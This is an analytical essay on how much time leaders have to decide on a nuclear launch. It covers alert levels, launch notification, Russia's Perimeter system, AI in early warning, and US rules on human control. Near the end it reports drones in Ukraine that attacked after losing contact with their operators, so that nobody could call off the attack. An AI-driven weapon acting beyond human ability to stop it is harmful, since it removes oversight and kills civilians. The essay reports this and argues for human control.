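The United States keeps about 400 Minuteman III missiles in silos, ready to launch within minutes of an order. It also keeps some of its missile submarines on patrol, but its bombers have not been on routine alert since 1991. The president can still order a launch under attack. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration said the country keeps this option but does not rely on it, because enough of its forces should survive a first strike. For most of the past decade, Congress has used its annual defence acts to forbid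 the Pentagon from lowering the alert level of the land-based missiles.

Russia's published doctrine, which President Vladimir Putin revised in November 2024, allows him to use nuclear weapons in certain conditions, including when there is reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies. This permits launch on warning but doesn't require it. It is also unclear how large an attack would justify a launch. In 2000 Forden and colleagues reported that Russian experts spoke of a massive attack, while some Western analysts believed a smaller one would be enough. Podvig thinks that in 1983 Soviet leaders would have waited for explosions before launching, but his view concerns an older system, and the current doctrine doesn't make clear whether Putin would wait.

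Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, estimated that the United States and Russia each deployed about 1,400 strategic warheads and could fire hundreds of them within minutes. New START, which capped those deployments, expired in February 2026.

### Taking missiles off high alert

A government can slow a launch in two ways. It can drop the plan to fire on warning and leave the missiles as they are, or alter the missiles so that crews need hours or days to make them ready.

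Kimball argues for the first, and wants every nuclear-armed state to rule out using nuclear weapons before it has confirmed a nuclear explosion on its own soil. He considers launch under attack unnecessary because a large part of each arsenal would survive even a massive strike and could devastate the attacker. This argument is more convincing for the United States, with its submarines at sea, than for Russia. Forden and colleagues point out that the Trident II missile, which entered service in 1989, in theory let American submarines destroy almost all of Russia's land-based missiles before they left the ground. A Russian general who accepted that analysis would see the pledge Kimball proposes as a much larger concession than an American general would.

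Physical changes that delay a launch can protect decision time, because a missile that takes a day to launch can't be fired in response to a false alarm that lasts half an hour. Such changes have a precedent. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took US bombers and 450 older Minuteman II missiles off alert, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded within days by standing down about 500 Soviet missiles. In 1997 Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel wanted the United States and Russia to go much further.

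Critics answer that an enemy could destroy the slower missiles before crews made them ready. They also fear that in a crisis, two countries that store their warheads separately from their missiles would race to refit them, a risk that doesn't arise with missiles that always stand ready. The country that finished first would have a few hours in which a strike would meet little retaliation, so each government would have a reason to start early, and its rival's satellites would probably notice.

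Submarines on patrol weaken both objections, since an attacker who won the re-alerting race would still face retaliation from them. This again helps the United States more than Russia. The critics' point also applies mainly to crises, whereas missiles that take longer to launch would protect best on ordinary days. In the model by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, treating every alarm in calm times as false cut the median risk of accidental war by two-thirds. If the model's inputs are sound, storing warheads would have roughly the same effect. The model can't be used to estimate how much a re-alerting race would add to the remaining risk.

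A pledge like Kimball's avoids a race to ready missiles because they stay ready. But inspectors cannot verify it, and a president could abandon it just when it was needed.

### Warning the other side before a launch

A third measure is meant to prevent false alarms without changing the weapons. Since 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of any ICBM or SLBM launch, including the launch area and the expected impact area. The agreement did not cover the research rocket Norway launched in 1995, though Norway had sent notice anyway.

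Launch notification can work even during a war. On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Pentagon confirmed that Moscow had notified it shortly beforehand through the channel the two countries use to reduce nuclear risks, and the Kremlin said it gave 30 minutes' notice. The missile can carry nuclear warheads but had none. Advance notice lets officers compare the track they see with the one they were told to expect, though it can't prove that a missile has no nuclear warhead.

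A more ambitious plan would have let American and Russian officers watch for launches together, using data from both countries' sensors. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced in September 1998 that they would share warning data, and in June 2000 Clinton and Putin signed an agreement for a joint centre in Moscow. The centre never opened, first because the two governments could not agree on taxes and legal liability, and then because relations worsened. They had tried the idea once, around New Year 2000, when people feared that computers would mishandle the date. Russian officers sat with Americans in Colorado Springs and watched American warning data.

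Such a centre would have helped most with errors like the Soviet alarm of 1983, because American satellites would have shown no launch from Montana. Although a Russian officer would be asking the suspected attacker whether an attack was under way, the Americans would find it hard to keep faking data for half an hour, and their silence would itself be a warning. The centre would have been less useful against a submarine attack on Moscow, which might leave less than ten minutes to decide.

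Forden and colleagues warn that smaller arsenals alone may not solve this problem. If treaties cut land-based missiles deeply, more of the American arsenal will be at sea, where Russian satellites had the greatest difficulty watching, and ambiguous events could become harder to clear up. Russia has since built new radars and begun replacing its satellites, so the paper's findings from 2000 about gaps in coverage do not describe today's network.

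### Perimeter, or how to make waiting bearable

The Soviet Union found another way to gain time, which was to make sure that retaliation would follow even if the leaders waited too long. Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand" in the West, reached full service in 1985. Accounts by people who worked on it describe roughly this sequence:

1. In a crisis, the leadership activates the system by sending a preliminary command.
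2. A duty crew in a deep bunker watches for two things, nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and a loss of contact with the General Staff.
3. If both occur, the crew launches command rockets, which fly across the country and transmit launch orders by radio to the surviving missiles.

The designers considered a fully automatic version, but the system kept people at the third step.

Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Perimeter, argued that the system made the world safer. A leader told of incoming missiles could activate it and wait. If the warning was false, no explosions would follow and he could switch it off. If it was true, the country would still retaliate after his death. In the earlier calculation, Perimeter lowers the loss from failing to act on a real warning, so an attack has to be more probable before launching makes sense.

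After a real explosion and a loss of communications, the crew, a handful of officers underground, would decide whether to start a full nuclear retaliation, with nobody to ask and no way to learn what had happened. They would have been trained for that moment, and their evidence would be much better than Petrov's, since sensors would have registered actual explosions. The worry is that one accidental detonation together with a communications failure could look to them like the destruction of the state.

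The Soviet Dead Hand system did not deter anyone while it was secret, and American analysts first described it publicly in 1993. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still in service. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, alluded to it in a public quarrel with Donald Trump, who announced the next day that he had moved two nuclear submarines. Nobody outside the Russian command knows whether today's version works as the Soviet one did.

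### Would AI analysis give leaders more time?

American commanders hope to gain time by understanding warnings sooner. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which took over SAC's nuclear role, expects artificial intelligence to sort sensor data faster than officers can, giving the president more time to decide. According to Breaking Defense's *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems*, STRATCOM's commander at the time stressed the technology's strategic advantages and said that a human must stay in the loop. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* predicts that AI will appear first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools.

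How much time better software could save depends on what officers are waiting for. It could plausibly have shortened the alert of 3 June 1980, which continued long after NORAD had judged the displays false, but it can't make a missile rise above a radar's horizon any earlier. Saving time would matter most in a submarine attack, where even one minute would be a lot. Software might also save time by reducing false alarms, if it could learn to tell sunlit clouds from rocket plumes.

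Podvig is sceptical. On his blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, he asked in 2023 what would have happened in June 1980 if the officers had seen a situation assessment from a sophisticated AI system instead of a row of numbers. The officers actually settled the matter partly by telephoning NORAD. Such a call might not help if NORAD did not know how the AI system had reached its assessment.

The faulty chip's output was recognizable as an error because it included nonsense, such as 220 missiles that had already landed. A system built to turn scattered data into a coherent picture would probably remove such nonsense, so its mistakes would look more like an attack. The remedy is to keep the raw sensor data on a separate display, as SAC had, and require officers to look at it.

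Computers have always processed the information on which people base nuclear decisions, and Podvig does not think AI is a complete break with the past. He suspects that the difference may be one of degree, and he considers the assumptions built into a command system more important than its technology.

Machine learning adds a difficulty that older software did not have, because it learns from examples and there are no recordings of a nuclear attack. Engineers would have to train a warning system on simulations, test launches and false alarms, and nobody could check it against a real attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) attributes some of the risks to the nature of machine learning itself, but acknowledges that the technology can help with maintenance and planning. Its first principle is that people keep meaningful control of nuclear decisions.

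Small errors could also reinforce each other. Arms Control Today's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI used for one task can amplify the effect of other inputs on a nuclear decision, and that no model or simulation captures the whole command system in a real crisis. If one program overstated a rival's hostility in an intelligence summary, and another used that summary to classify a radar track, an officer would see two alarming reports that looked independent. Data from the Patriot batteries in 2003 appeared to corroborate each other in much the same way.

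### What is taking time away

Missiles launched from closer to their targets usually arrive sooner. The INF Treaty of 1987 removed the Pershing II and all other American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The treaty ended in 2019, and the Oreshnik has a range it would have banned.

Hypersonic glide vehicles are no faster than an ICBM's warhead, but they leave less time for decisions. A glider flies lower than a ballistic warhead, so ground radars detect it later, and it can turn, so officers may not know its target until the last minutes. Doubt about the target, like the doubt a Soviet training missile caused in March 1980, could last for most of a glider's flight. Infrared satellites would still detect the launch, which makes them more important and more attractive to attack.

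In May 2024 Ukrainian drones struck an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia. The radar faced south, well away from the northern routes of American ICBMs, and Ukraine was fighting a conventional war. But in a crisis Russian officers, like NORAD officers by Blair's account, may treat an unexplained sensor failure as a possible sign of attack. Corrupted data can have a similar effect. In 1980 Hart and Goldwater feared that an enemy might confuse command posts by feeding them false information, which Podvig compares to a modern cyberattack.

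The decision time that governments lose through their own choices is harder to measure. Correll, STRATCOM's current commander, has said that the country that first fully harnesses AI for sensing, planning and command will have a "profound, possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He also wants AI to preserve human judgment and reduce the risk of miscalculation. Those aims conflict if both sides use the minutes they save to act sooner. If analysts finish three minutes early, a president has three more minutes to decide only if his deadline stays the same, and a rival who can strike faster makes that deadline earlier.

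Conventional war shows where this pressure leads. In early 2026 US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of a campaign, with help from AI, according to the Homeland Security News Wire commentary *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, but many people worked in parallel, so the average doesn't show how long anyone considered a particular strike. The commentary also describes reports from Ukraine of drones that attacked after losing contact with their operators, and of a Russian drone that killed three civilians and apparently had no antenna through which an operator could reach it. In those cases a person decided to launch the drone, but nobody could call off the attack afterwards.

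### Rules that keep people in control

The Washington Times (2024) reported that in August 2024 the United States was urging other countries to accept limits on AI in nuclear launch decisions, and China was refusing. Three months later, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their political statement covered only that principle and included no means of verification.

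American law followed in December. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. It also supports using AI to strengthen the security of early-warning networks. The section therefore protects the steps after the president's decision but leaves open how much of the advice before it comes from a machine.

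A broader rule, in guidance accompanying Biden's National Security Memorandum-25 of October 2024, forbade agencies to use AI to remove the human from actions critical to informing or executing the president's decision. President Trump rescinded both the memorandum and its guidance in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced them, does not mention nuclear weapons in its public text, though it provides for a classified annex. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor and correct them.

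Analysts disagree about whether the memorandum makes AI governance more cautious. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from cautious governance to fast adoption. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes it and an earlier order on AI security as a turn towards caution, after an initial period in which companies were fairly unrestricted. The memorandum supports Klare's view on testing and control of the technology. But the public rules on human judgment in nuclear decisions cover less than they did in 2025, because section 1638 doesn't apply to informing the president.

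For other weapons, the main text is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon last revised it in January 2023, and Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by early September 2026. The 2023 version requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that this phrase has never had a clear definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a similar lack of agreement about the term "autonomous weapons".

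The directive comes closest to a rule about time when it defines a supervised autonomous weapon as one whose operators can stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. It also exempts some of these weapons from senior review, including those that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. The exemption is reasonable for a salvo of ballistic missiles, but it also covers the situation in which Patriot crews had the least time to recognise a friendly aircraft.

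In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a more detailed framework in its draft defence act for fiscal 2027. According to Liang, it would bar the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. For other weapons, operators would have to be able to supervise the system, intervene, and take manual control if it failed. The House committee's version left more decisions to the Pentagon, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that it would require guidelines for systems that merely recommend or influence a use of force. Automation bias depends on such advisory systems. Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate's text would get through Congress.

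| Text | Standing in summer 2026 | What people must do | Time to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Political commitment | Control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Not mentioned |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Law, as a statement of policy | Act to carry out the president's decision | Not mentioned |
| Guidance under Memorandum-25, 2024 | Rescinded | Take part in informing and executing the decision | Not mentioned |
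| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Pentagon under orders to update it | Exercise "appropriate" judgment | Enough to stop a supervised weapon before unacceptable damage |
| Senate committee draft, 2026 | Not law | Supervise, intervene, take over manually | No minimum |

None of these texts guarantees decision-makers a set amount of time to think. A president who approved a launch thirty seconds after reading a computer's assessment would satisfy section 1638. The Iranian operator who shot down Flight PS752 and the captain of the *Gettysburg* both had full control of their air-defence weapons, so a rule requiring only a human decision would not have changed the outcome in either case.

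A fixed minimum decision time would be a poor substitute, because ten seconds could be too long against a missile and useless to an operator whose telephone line is dead. Some of the Senate committee's provisions concern how people can use the time they have. Controllers would have to receive adequate monitoring data, and the Pentagon would have to test whether systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. However, the office responsible for those tests faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and order a study of whether soldiers who rely on AI lose the skills they need when it is wrong.
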